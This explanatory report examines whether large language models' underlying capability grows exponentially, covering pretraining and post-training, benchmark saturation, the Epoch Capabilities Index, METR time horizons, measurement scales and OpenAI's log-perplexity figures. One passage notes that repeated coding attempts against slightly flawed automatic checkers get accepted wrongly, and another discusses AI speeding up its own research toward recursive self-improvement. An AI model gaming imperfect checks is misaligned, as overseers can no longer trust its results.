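# Is AI progress sustained by exponential growth in underlying capabilities, and what would count as evidence?

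## The claim and the background it needs

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. AI products built on these models are plainly improving. The question is whether the models' underlying ability is growing exponentially, meaning by a constant factor in each equal period of time, or whether the improvement comes from something else, such as fast-rising spending or better use of models that change little. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to extrapolate, because spending can stop growing for reasons unrelated to what models can learn, and easy product improvements eventually run out.

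### How developers make and use a model

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Developers set most of the weights during pretraining, when they run the network over an immense body of text and code. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is the base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could barely follow an instruction.

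Post-training is all the training after that. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that human raters prefer. They also reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. This last technique, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, helps produce reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024.

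A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before its final answer. Longer chains use more inference compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. A company can therefore often get better answers by using more compute on each question, without changing the model's weights. Extra inference compute can also improve an ordinary model's results if software has the model generate many solutions and then keeps the best one.

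Developers then turn the model into a product. They connect it to web search, a memory, or a computer on which it can run code, and they write software, known as scaffolding or a harness, that lets it work through a task in many steps. A model set up this way is an agent. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. In December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor gave an example of the difference in *Is AI progress slowing down?*. The models in ChatGPT had been good at writing code for some time, but they could not run code that used the internet until that month, when the product improved although the models stayed the same.

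The same visible improvement can therefore come from a new base model, more post-training of an old one, longer reasoning or a better harness, and companies often don't disclose which. Elicitation means getting a model to show abilities it already has, and much of the dispute is over how much of the recent gains it explains.

### Some terms of measurement

A benchmark is a set of test problems, kept apart from the training data, with a metric that reduces performance to a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses roughly this definition. As models improve, benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* reports that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86 per cent, and GPT-5 scored only a few points more. After GPT-4,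 only 14 points remained on the scale, so no model could have repeated the earlier 42-point gain.

This report often uses two measures that try to get around the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

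"Model generation" can mean a new name, a new base model or a new level of ability, and these often don't coincide. Counting generations by name partly reflects marketing decisions. Obsolete argues that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to its second reasoning model, announced in December 2024, and that this model would have seemed to deserve the name more than the one that eventually got it.

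The frontier is the best models in existence at a given date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include every general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art. Where the frontier lies also depends on whether unreleased models count, since laboratories keep some of their strongest ones in-house.

### How the dispute developed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, it was about ten times larger than the model behind the original ChatGPT, and much better. Most observers expected a still larger GPT-5 to follow soon and bring another jump. Their expectation rested on "scaling laws", which OpenAI researchers had published in 2020. These describe how a model's log-perplexity (its average error in predicting text it has not seen) falls as developers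 increase its size, data and computation. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* compares them to Moore's law in computer chips, which is an observation and a prediction rather than a law of nature. Believers in scaling went further, as an agency report in Hürriyet Daily News, *Is artificial intelligence's meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, recalls. They held that enough data and computing power would by themselves produce artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that matches people in all areas. The scaling laws did not justify that belief, because they describe prediction error rather than usefulness. Even a scaling law that held perfectly would not have shown how much more useful the next model would be.

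OpenAI had still not released GPT-5 by November 2024, when, within five days, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg all reported trouble with AI companies' next models. In Understanding AI's summary, OpenAI's new model, code-named Orion, beat its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. A coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year and perhaps the best-known champion of scaling, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "There is no wall" without elaborating.

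Narayanan and his co-authors argued that the reports established less than the headlines suggested. They accepted that laboratories had trained larger models and held them back, but saw several possible reasons. Very large training runs can fail for engineering reasons, a model might be too small an improvement to be worth releasing, or its developers might still be trying to improve it by fine-tuning. They also warned against taking insiders' claims about scaling at face value, whether optimistic or pessimistic. Sutskever had promoted scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money, and he now ran a start-up with far less capital than its rivals, which gave him a reason to say that scale mattered less.

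GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to a cool reception. New Scientist saw it as a sign that progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the writer Cal Newport called the product "just fine", a little better than earlier models in some uses and worse in others. More than 4,000 users signed a petition to get the older GPT-4o back.

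Obsolete objected that critics were comparing GPT-4 with the much older technology it replaced, but GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old. On tests where scores could still rise substantially, GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, solved 2.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real coding problems, while GPT-5 solved 65 per cent. Obsolete accepted that GPT-5 might mark a relative slowdown, but objected to calling it a "wall".

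Opinion shifted again that winter, this time because of coding agents. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the previous November's models, among them Anthropic's Opus 4.5, as an inflection point. He thought they were only incrementally better, but that the increment had tipped them "across an invisible capability line" and suddenly put many harder coding problems within reach. By the middle of the year Ethan Mollick was writing in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that people who used to guide a chatbot step by step were increasingly handing whole tasks to agents and checking the results. But when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow", though he promised much larger gains ahead (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*).

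In autumn 2026 the debate moved from whether AI progress had slowed to whether it was speeding up. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that the company's models were improving markedly faster than before October 2025, and that help from AI probably explained most of the change. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's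 research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), the commentator Zvi conceded that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single step up, at Anthropic's model Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thought the unreleased internal models ruled this out. Public releases continued to get mixed reactions, as Willison reported in mid-November about the newest model in OpenAI's Astra line.

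### Three readings of the record

People who accept all of these events still disagree about what explains them. The three main positions overlap somewhat, since spending and ability could both be growing exponentially.

**Capability is growing exponentially, or faster.** Mollick holds this view and uses it to explain why progress feels like a string of shocks. On an exponential curve, each change over a fixed period is larger than the one before, so a smooth trend can leave an agent useless for a job in one season and good at it in the next. That would fit Willison's invisible line. In a stronger version, AI helps to build better AI, so the rate of growth itself rises. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within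 a year. She had not worked on the Anthropic assessment or seen the unredacted text, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her asking for far more and better concrete evidence. Critics such as Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, object that the steep curves come from tidy test tasks, while OpenAI's and Google's own records of everyday research work show agents succeeding reliably only on much shorter jobs.

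**Progress is real but steady, and it depends on exponentially rising resources.** Suppose that every tenfold increase in resources produces about the same improvement. A laboratory that multiplies its resources by ten at regular intervals will then improve at a regular pace, but each step will require ten times the resources of the last. On this view, progress continues as long as investors can keep multiplying their spending, and slows when they cannot. Even then, more money may not be enough. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil told Time that every tenfold scale-up calls for different innovations, though he did not take this to mean that AI progress would slow overall. The same reasoning offers an explanation for the acceleration claimed in 2026. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration,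 while leaving open how much AI contributed. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These findings could both be right, because training compute is only one of several inputs.

**Recent gains come mostly from elicitation and product work.** Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. When bigger pretraining runs stopped producing much better cars, he argues, the industry went back to tuning the ones it had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this view some support, finding that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Narayanan and his co-authors think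 it might take a decade or more to build products that make full use of the abilities models had in 2024, so software could keep improving for years even if the models did not. If this view is right, gains should be patchy, and largest where answers are easy to check. Early results for o1 fit that pattern, with big improvements on mathematics and physics exams and almost none on English. Some of the methods also stop helping quickly. When Narayanan's group had models attempt coding tasks repeatedly until an automatic checker accepted a solution, even slight flaws in the checker meant that, in many realistic settings, performance peaked at about ten attempts and then declined. The car comparison assumes that post-training adds little that the base model did not already contain. If reinforcement learning teaches a model to do things it could not do before, the same gains count as growth in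 underlying capability.

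## What "exponential" can mean when capability has no natural unit

A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same proportion in every equal period. If it starts at x₀ and grows at a rate r, after time t it equals x₀ × e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. It doubles every (ln 2)/r units of time. For example, savings at 7 per cent interest double about every ten years, whether the account holds a hundred pounds or a million. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line.

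Other kinds of growth can look much like exponential growth for a while. Linear growth adds the same amount each period, so its proportional growth rate falls as the total rises. Logistic growth starts out almost exponential but slows as it nears a ceiling, tracing an S-shaped curve. Halfway to the ceiling, its proportional growth rate has fallen by half. Growth can also be faster than exponential, with a rising proportional rate, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forecasts of self-improving AI assume this kind of growth.

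Distinguishing exponential from linear growth takes a long series of data. Suppose a quantity grows exponentially until it has doubled, and a straight line is drawn from the first point to the last. At the midpoint the line is only 6 per cent too high, an error that noisy data would easily hide. If the line instead spans three doublings, it is 59 per cent too high at the midpoint, which is hard to miss.

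### Zeros, ratios and test scores

All of this assumes a scale on which proportions are meaningful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains this requirement with temperature. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C, whether measured in Celsius, Fahrenheit or kelvin. But 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because the Celsius zero is only the freezing point of water. Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios are not. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, which makes it a ratio scale, the only kind on which "twice as hot" makes sense. An ordinal scale is weaker than both and gives only the order of things.

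Strictly speaking, exponential growth needs a ratio scale. An interval scale, where the zero is arbitrary, can support only the weaker claim that the increases grow exponentially. For example, the series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at every step. If the zero moves by a hundred, the series becomes 101, 102, 104, 108, which no longer doubles, though the increases (1, 2, 4) still do. An ordinal scale supports neither claim, because anyone can stretch or squeeze the axis without changing the order, and doing so can turn a straight line into an exponential or an S-curve.

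Test scores are a ratio scale for counting right answers, but not for measuring ability. A pupil who gets six questions right is not 50 per cent better at maths than one who gets four. A score of zero seldom means no ability, full marks don't mean there is nothing left to learn, and the spacing in between depends on which questions the examiner picked. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that suddenly solves 60 more of them gains 20 percentage points, whether it has become much better at mathematics or has only gained one skill that 60 similar problems all required.

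### One series, three shapes

The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Statisticians often measure ability by the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model's ability on this log-odds scale goes from 0 to 1 to 2 in successive years. Its success rate then goes from 50 to 73 to 88 per cent, while its odds go from 1 to 2.7 to 7.4, multiplying by e each time. Ability has grown linearly while the odds have grown exponentially. The success rate seems to be slowing down, because it gains 23 points and then 15. If the series started three years earlier, at −3, the success rates would be 5, 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent, which form most of an S-shaped curve.

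The model is the same under all these descriptions, and each can be calculated exactly from the others, so more data would not settle which is right.

A real case comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. These researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability number for each of 179 models. Among models that set a new record on release, the number rose by about 0.55 units a year, in a roughly straight line. They then compared it with METR's time horizons and arrived at this conversion:

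time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Adding 0.55 to the capability multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. Linear growth in capability units therefore produces exponential growth in working time, which increases 7.6-fold a year and doubles about every 4 months. The table shows this trend over four years, along with the model's score on an imaginary benchmark, with difficulty set so that the model gets half the answers right after two years.

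| Years | Capability gained (units) | Time horizon (multiple of the first) | Score on the imaginary benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 7.6 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 58 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 440 | 90% |
| 4 | 2.20 | 3,400 | 99% |

The conversion is much less certain than the formula makes it look. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using a random sample of about 60 per cent of the models in METR's data, and tested it on the rest. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), compared with a median of 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data for the same test. But the yearly gain in capability has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units, and that range alone puts the doubling time between 3.4 and 5 months. They give "around 5 months" in their main text and 4 in a footnote.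 When they included the sparse data from before 2023, the yearly gain fell to 0.42 units, which would mean a doubling time of a little over five months by the same formula. They call this way of interpreting their scores "fairly speculative".

Small differences in the straight line also become very large after the conversion. Continuing the trend to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

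### How would exponential improvement look different?

In March 2026, *The Shape of the Thing*, a piece in Mollick's newsletter, attributed the arrival of useful AI agents to "rapid exponential improvement in AI abilities". *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a critical reply on Substack, counted eight uses of the word "exponential" and asked what the evidence was. Part of the evidence was a gallery of AI-generated pictures of otters on aeroplanes, made over three years. The reply asked how the pictures would look different if improvement had been merely linear or logistic. That question can't be answered because the pictures come with no numbers.

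Mollick also had charts of four benchmarks with exponential curves fitted to them. Scores on all four are capped at 100 per cent, so no exponential can describe them for long. On GPDval, which measures how often AI beats human experts at samples of professional work, the fitted curve doubled every 237 days and would pass 100 per cent around 21 April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the curve had already reached 100 per cent, and it overestimated each of the latest eight models. A run of errors in the same direction is a standard sign of the wrong curve. On Humanity's Last Exam, another set of hard questions, the curve was too high at both ends and too low in the middle, and a straight line would have fitted about as well. The reply concluded that the charts showed logistic growth, which implies a plateau. It added that Mollick had conceded on X that "technically"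 he meant logistic improvement.

This is a valid criticism of the charts, but it doesn't show that the models are approaching a plateau, because a percentage score has to flatten near the top however much the models improve. In the log-odds example, the last few scores alone would suggest a slowdown even though the odds were still multiplying by e every year. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* anticipates a similar objection and argues that a metric is either meaningful, in which case so is its ceiling, or meaningless, in which case nobody should plot it. That leaves out the most likely possibility, that a score ranks models reasonably well but is a poor guide to the distances between them. In that case, the ceiling is a property of the test, and the charts are weak evidence both for Mollick's claim and for the opposite one.

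The question in the reply can be answered once somebody fixes a unit. Exponential improvement would then mean that the measured quantity grows by the same factor in equal periods of time, over enough doublings to rule out a straight line, with no ceiling close by. The hard part is finding a unit that properly measures capability.

### The argument that there is no good y-axis

Lewis thinks AI capability has no natural unit. Of the two best-known charts of AI progress, the ECI rises in a gentle straight line, suggesting steady progress, while METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards, suggesting an explosion. He argues that the charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, as the conversion by Ho and colleagues implies, and that neither axis measures capability.

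He argues that any such chart requires two steps. The first is from the measurement to the thing measured, such as from test marks to skill at answering maths questions. The second is from that skill to what people care about, which is being good at maths. Both steps can be rough if the aim is only to say who is better, but to say how much better, they have to be nearly as exact as a law of nature. Occasionally they are, as when we say that a person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But no one can say what it would mean to be twice the footballer that Zinedine Zidane was. Running speed has a ratio scale and helps in football, yet football ability is not proportional to it.

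The ECI has trouble at both steps. It assumes that a benchmark score follows an S-curve as a model's capability rises past the benchmark's difficulty. Under that assumption, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent represents exactly the same gain in capability as a rise from 50 to 73. But when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent, the line fitted the data just as well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve). Lewis grants that swapping one common curve for another would change only the details. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Scores on chess puzzles and science questions, for example, need not follow the same shape. Without that assumption, the data give only the order of the models.

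A model of winning odds can give a capability scale real intervals, and even ratios. Chess ratings come from such a model, in which a player of double the strength has double the odds against every opponent, and a player of zero strength always loses. The same can be done for AI by treating each test question as an opponent. If a set of benchmarks all separated strong from weak models equally sharply, one more unit of ability would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every question. A commenter on Lewis's post argued that steady linear progress on such a scale is "exactly the same as exponential improvements", which is true of the odds of answering correctly. Lewis had already objected that the scale would then measure question answering, and the second step would still be missing. The best chess programs never lose to a human, so their odds of winning are practically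 infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

The relative sizes of the jumps between OpenAI's GPT models depend on the scale used to measure them. Many users felt that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 by more than GPT-5 improved on GPT-4. On Ho and colleagues' scale, however, the first jump was about 0.6 units and the second about 1. Lewis estimates that in minutes of time horizon, the second jump was around 30 times the first. Ho and colleagues suggest that users may have underrated GPT-5 because so many intermediate models came out before it, or that their own figures for the oldest models are unreliable. Lewis argues that the sizes of the gaps are products of the statistical model, so there is no reason to expect them to match users' impressions.

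Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also warns that other things need not be linear just because the ECI is. Lewis grants that intuition is enough to say that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, for example, the ECI raised to the power of 250, but he doesn't think this is nearly enough to support a claim about acceleration.

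His pessimism may not always be justified. Early thermometers had the same problem because mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so they give slightly different scales. Physicists solved this by improving their theory and their instruments together over a long time. AI has no comparable theory yet, and its measures disagree far more than those liquids did, with some rising in straight lines while others curve steeply upwards.

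### Units that do have ratios

The obvious reply to Lewis is to measure a quantity that already has a zero. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* is highly critical of benchmarks but makes an exception for "natural" quantities such as time horizons and AI agents' profits.

Human working time is the strongest candidate for a unit of capability. Two hours is twice one hour, so "the time horizon doubled in four months" is a meaningful claim that could be false. The claim can hold even if it's unclear whose time to use. According to Lewis, METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers on tasks from METR's code. If every task took a tenth of the time, every horizon would shrink to a tenth, but the doubling time would stay the same.

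A separate question is whether capability is proportional to the time horizon. Lewis points out that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If horizon equals capability, that single update added more capability than the whole previous history of computing. This sounds absurd, which shows that the time horizon isn't what people ordinarily mean by capability. But it is no objection to the claim that horizons grow exponentially, because each doubling in an exponential adds more than all the earlier ones together. The number of transistors on a chip grew this way during a run of Moore's law, and nobody thought the count was wrong.

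Lewis's better argument is that the time a person needs for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. A child can work out a times-table entry in a minute, while someone without the training might need weeks of study to answer a doctoral exam question. Studies of how long people take on test questions fit this idea, since the times tend to spread out by multiples rather than by equal amounts. If it is correct, and the difficulty an AI can handle rises at a constant rate, its horizon will grow exponentially because of how human task times scale. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post suggested taking the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a straight line. Lewis replied that this is a choice about how to draw the chart, and that it leaves open whether capability tracks the horizon or its logarithm. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* raises a different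 doubt, that once models are reliable enough to benefit from longer runs, horizons could grow because developers let them run for longer.

**Error rates** also have a true zero, but the size of an improvement depends on whether one counts errors or successes. A model that goes from 98 to 99 per cent correct has halved its errors but increased its successes by only about 1 per cent. For an aircraft's autopilot, errors matter most, and nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a per cent. Lewis suggests that for scientific discovery, going from no successes to a few could be worth more than every later improvement. The average error in predicting text is a more basic measure of the same type. He compares it to human reaction time, which is somewhat correlated with intelligence, although a person who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

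One way to measure exponential change is to fix a level of performance and track how fast the resources needed to reach it fall. An ordinal scale is enough to establish that two models perform equally well, and the resources each one used can then be compared as a ratio. Ho and colleagues tried this with training computation and found a median fall of about tenfold a year, but the estimates ranged from twofold to four-hundredfold and they consider the method unreliable. Even a precise figure would measure efficiency rather than capability, since a model that matches its predecessor with a tenth of the computation isn't ten times as capable.

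Money can also measure what AI is worth to its users, and Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad because people care about them directly. But they are only loosely tied to the other measures. In his summary of METR's studies of software developers, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five while AI's effect on developers' productivity went from roughly −20 per cent to, with many caveats, +20 per cent. Even with a good unit, a trend may not last. One reader of his post observed that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, its revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

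So the reply holds for horizons, costs and revenues taken separately, since each can grow exponentially in the full mathematical sense. For someone deciding what work to hand over next year, the length of task a model can finish may also be more useful to know than its general capability. But the reply fails if "exponential" is meant to describe general capability, because the answer then depends on whether we measure capability by the time horizon or by its logarithm, and the data don't determine which to use.

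### Which claims survive a change of scale

A claim that uses only the order of the models holds on any scale that preserves that order. For example, if one model has a longer time horizon than another, the logarithm of its horizon is also larger. Changing the scale also doesn't affect claims about firsts, such as a model solving a problem that no earlier model could solve, or about delays, such as one company reaching a level eight months after another.

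*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes two of Google's Gemini 3 models. One seemed to solve about 60 per cent of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 5 per cent of its hardest, while the other solved about 40 and 20 per cent. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems are given.

Claims about the size of a step, such as "a major leap", "halfway to human level" or any change of slope, require a scale with equal intervals. Ho and colleagues found a change of slope in April 2024, when the yearly gain almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. Lewis suggests that new benchmarks could explain it. Many appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and he estimates that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. This change in the measure could make a constant rate of improvement look like an acceleration.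 He calls his evidence far from conclusive, and the acceleration may well be real. However, Ho and colleagues' method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none.

A doubling time needs a true zero as well, and the capability scale has none. Ho and colleagues set its zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, an increase of 66 per cent. If the zero had been one unit lower, the increase would have been 40 per cent. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index, and GPT-5 now scores 150. The doubling time of about four months appears only after the scores are converted into human working time, and it applies to working time rather than to the scores.

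## Underlying capability and the quality of the base model

Scores and time horizons measure how a model performs with particular tools, a particular prompt and a limit on how long it may run. People who ask about underlying capability want to assess the model itself, apart from that set-up. They can do this in at least three ways, which lead to different conclusions about some of the most important recent models.

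One way to assess underlying capability is to judge a model by its base alone, on the assumption that pretraining fixes how capable the model is and later work only brings out what is already there. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI development in roughly these terms in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He writes that developers pretrain a model on a very large body of data and then use prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to elicit its "latent capabilities". He calls this a simplified view and grants that newer methods can blur the line between the stages.

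Underlying capability can also mean the best performance that any elicitation could get out of a model. This is probably closest to the ordinary sense of the phrase, but nobody can observe it. An evaluator who tries many prompts and tools establishes only a lower bound, because someone else may later get more out of the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* handles this uncertainty by making two forecasts for AI agents on each benchmark. The lower one is for unoptimised agents that use no extra inference compute, and the higher one assumes better scaffolds, tools and prompts.

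This definition also needs a limit on how much training counts as elicitation. Given enough examples, a developer could teach a network with random weights to do whatever a finished model does, but nobody would say the random network could do it before the training.

A more practical definition of capability is what a model achieves on a fixed budget, with the same tools, number of attempts and running time as every other model. Epoch AI built an index from a test of this kind, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Anyone can observe the result, but it depends on the budget the tester picked.

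Whether OpenAI's o1 was an advance depends on which of these definitions is used. Its base model predicted text almost exactly as well as that of GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason at length, yet o1 was much better at mathematics and science. Judged by the base model alone, o1 was essentially no advance. Judged by the best possible elicitation, it was an advance only if reinforcement learning taught it something that nobody could have drawn out of the older base model. Otherwise, people had underestimated what the older model could already do. Under a fixed budget, the answer depends on the budget's size, because o1 has no room to reason in a one-line answer but can make much better use of several thousand words than GPT-4o could.

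The definition chosen also affects whether progress appears to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four metrics, but on the WeirdML index a single straight line fitted the whole period best. Epoch tentatively suggests that this is because the test gives models limited resources, a situation developers have not targeted in their recent reinforcement learning. It also notes that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute all arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them.

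### How log-perplexity works

Base quality is the easiest of the three to quantify. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester repeats this for each token to be predicted, then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

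Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after "I", "like" a probability of 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, 2.30, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that power, which is 10. The model has done about as well as if it had guessed at random among ten equally likely tokens each time. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

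A low figure means the model predicts one particular body of text well. Raschka stresses that it does not measure success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how closely it still tracks the performance people perceive.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's essay gave log-perplexities for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on internal company code held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began to settle open problems in mathematics came later and scored about 0.76.

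The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token was 37 per cent for GPT-3.5, 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 47 per cent for the later model. These differences compound over a passage. The later model's gain of 0.15 per token over GPT-4 adds up to 150 over a thousand tokens, so it assigns the actual passage a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher than GPT-4 does. A perfect compression program that used the later model's predictions would make the file about 16 per cent smaller than one that used GPT-4's. Pachocki relies on this equivalence between prediction and compression when he describes pretraining as the training of a compressor.

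He then matches levels of loss to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, and models with a loss below 0.8 had what he calls "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs came after it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76. He expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would assign the right token a probability of about 50 per cent, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

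Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, which limits what can be predicted from the curve. Abilities were matched to losses only after the fact. The match also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because models with lower loss usually also get newer post-training. A cleaner test would give the same post-training to several base models with different losses and compare the results.

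METR analysed the figures two days after OpenAI published them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

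The figure of seven depends on averaging over a period in which the loss fell very unevenly. Most of the decline before 2026 came between GPT-3.5, in 2022, and GPT-4, in March 2023, when the loss fell by 0.08. Over the next two years, up to the reasoning model o3, it fell by less than 0.01. The pace of 2026 is dozens of times faster than in those two years. But the earlier drop took between four and twelve months, depending on which GPT-3.5 model is used as the starting point, so it may have been as fast as anything in 2026. Release dates are also a poor guide to when a laboratory finished pretraining. OpenAI's curve could therefore show pretraining returning to an earlier pace rather than exceeding it.

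The steep line also covers less than ten months and a handful of models. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to research and investment in computing that began long before it, and less to automation.

### Three years at nearly the same loss

OpenAI's curve is also the best evidence for the elicitation view. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the curve as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model.

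Other figures for the same years are consistent with his claim. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in an article that included Anthropic's own loss curve. He listed several models' losses alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The table gives his numbers for OpenAI's models as reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an account of the article by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

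| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But o1 scored over 15 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss, and o3 scored 22 points higher with almost none. GPT-4.5 therefore ranks third in ability, despite having the best base model in the table. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses were nearly equal, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

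The gains continued up to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147 for o3. The jump on SWE-bench Verified from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 also happened in these years.

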